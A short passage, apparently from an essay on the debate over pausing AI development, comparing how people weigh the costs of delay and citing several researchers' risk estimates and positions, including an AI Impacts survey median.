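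People also disagree about how much harm a pause would do. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases within a few years will count the people who would die during the delay, while someone who cares mainly about the very long-term future will accept a ten-year delay if it makes that future even slightly safer.

Real opinions vary in the same way. Soares has one of the highest estimates and wants a ban. Amodei's estimate is 25%, compared with a median of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey, yet he considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. The AI researchers in that survey were split almost equally between those who preferred faster development, slower development and the current speed. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to join Anthropic and help design Claude's character. He still thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe is substantial, and he supports restraint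 in building more capable AI.
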